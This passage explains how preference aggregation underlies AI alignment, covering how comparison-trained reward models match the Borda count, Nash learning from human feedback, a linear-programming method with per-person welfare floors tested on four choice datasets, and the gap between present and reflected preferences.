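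The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves that these scores rank answers exactly as Borda would, if there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give every answer any score. When the scores fit best, each answer's predicted chance of beating a random rival equals its actual chance, which is its Borda score divided by a constant. A higher score from the model always means a higher predicted chance, so the model's scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

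In the earlier five-person example, B beats a random rival 70% of the time and A beats one 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B higher, even though a majority prefers A.

When groups have different views, this favours compromise answers over answers that one group loves and another hates. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but groups can lose influence for arbitrary reasons. Adding near-copies of some answers can change the scores of others. Some developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which turns the rule into Copeland's rule and ignores the size of each majority. A reward model that has to calculate its scores from a fixed set of features can even rank an answer below one that everyone likes less.

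The comparisons also leave out how much people care. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that real systems may not follow the Borda count exactly. The result also depends on which answers the developers show people, who compares them, and whether people's preferences fit the scoring formula. Even a large group has little influence if its members rarely label the relevant pairs.

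A newer method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, trains the chatbot towards a maximal lottery without using the scores. According to the survey, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare under a standard model of noise in people's comparisons. As the comparisons become more reliable, the worst case for Borda-like training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning.

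### Maximizing welfare over a model's parameters

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and people's welfare depends on them in a complicated way. In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, the search for the best parameters becomes a linear problem.

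They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the model makes a known mix of choices between two options. A person's welfare is how much better off they are than if the model tossed a coin for every choice. The model's *impact* is a list with one number per feature. For each choice, the first option's value for that feature minus the second's is multiplied by the model's probability of picking the first option minus one half, and the average of these products over all choices is the number in the list. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's welfare, so total welfare is linear in the impact.

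The possible impacts form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents, because the model's probability for each choice can range from 0 to 1. Without further conditions, the best model averages everyone's weights and picks the higher-scoring option in each choice.

Suppose Ann cares only about a recipient's need, with a weight of 1, and Bob cares only about the recipient's closeness, with a weight of 3. In one choice, the first option is better by 2 units of need and worse by 1 unit of closeness. The model picks the second option, which leaves Ann 1 worse off and Bob 1.5 better off than a coin toss would. In another choice, the first option is better by 3 units of need and worse by half a unit of closeness. The model picks the first, which leaves Ann 1.5 better off and Bob 0.75 worse off than a coin toss would. Over the two choices, Ann gains 0.5 and Bob gains 0.75 compared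 with tossing a coin each time.

Designers can also require that nobody's welfare fall below a set floor. This adds one linear condition per person, and the problem becomes a linear program. With 20 features and 8.2 billion people, these conditions have 164 billion coefficients, about four times as many as the largest program Deza and colleagues reported solving.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on four sets of human choices:

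| Choice | Features | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 5 | About 400 per person |
| Which organization gets donated food | 7 | 45 from each of 19 people |
| Whom a self-driving car spares | 20 | 100 to 500 per person |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 15 | At least 20 from each of 2,387 people |

The food data come from *WeBuildAI* and the car data from Moral Machine. In the chatbot data, maximizing total welfare, standard training, and a method equivalent to letting a randomly chosen person decide each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people were hard to protect. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mainly about how much things mattered, whereas in the car and chatbot data they wanted different things.

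The result depends on the choice of features. If the features leave out something people care about, the welfare guarantees cover only an approximation of people's preferences. If training also changes how the model represents the options, the guarantees may no longer hold exactly.

The polytope also doesn't solve the problem of linked policies. In these tests, each choice has two given options, and no choice restricts another. The method allows extra features for combinations, such as one for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 yes-or-no questions, and could then compare any two complete policies quickly. But finding the best of all 2¹⁰⁰ policies would be NP-hard, even for one person with every weight known, because it would include the maximum cut problem, which Peters used to prove the Kemeny rule hard.

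### Present and idealized preferences

All these systems predict people's present preferences, though the food project also gave participants a chance to reflect. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones. When she wrote down her rules, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then answered new comparisons to see whether she could apply that rule consistently. Thirteen participants retrained their models by answering new comparisons after writing rules.

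Another participant rejected his learned model in favor of his own rules, although the model predicted 90% of his answers and the rules predicted only 76%. He thought that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

The method of reflection also affected the outcome. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organizations, whereas the volunteer found writing rules "robotic". Some people's rules changed as a result. Anyone extrapolating preferences would have to decide which kind of reflection counts, and two defensible choices could give the same person different volitions.

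Lee and colleagues could test their models by asking people 50 new questions, but nobody can test models of idealized preferences this way, because the people who hold those preferences don't exist yet.
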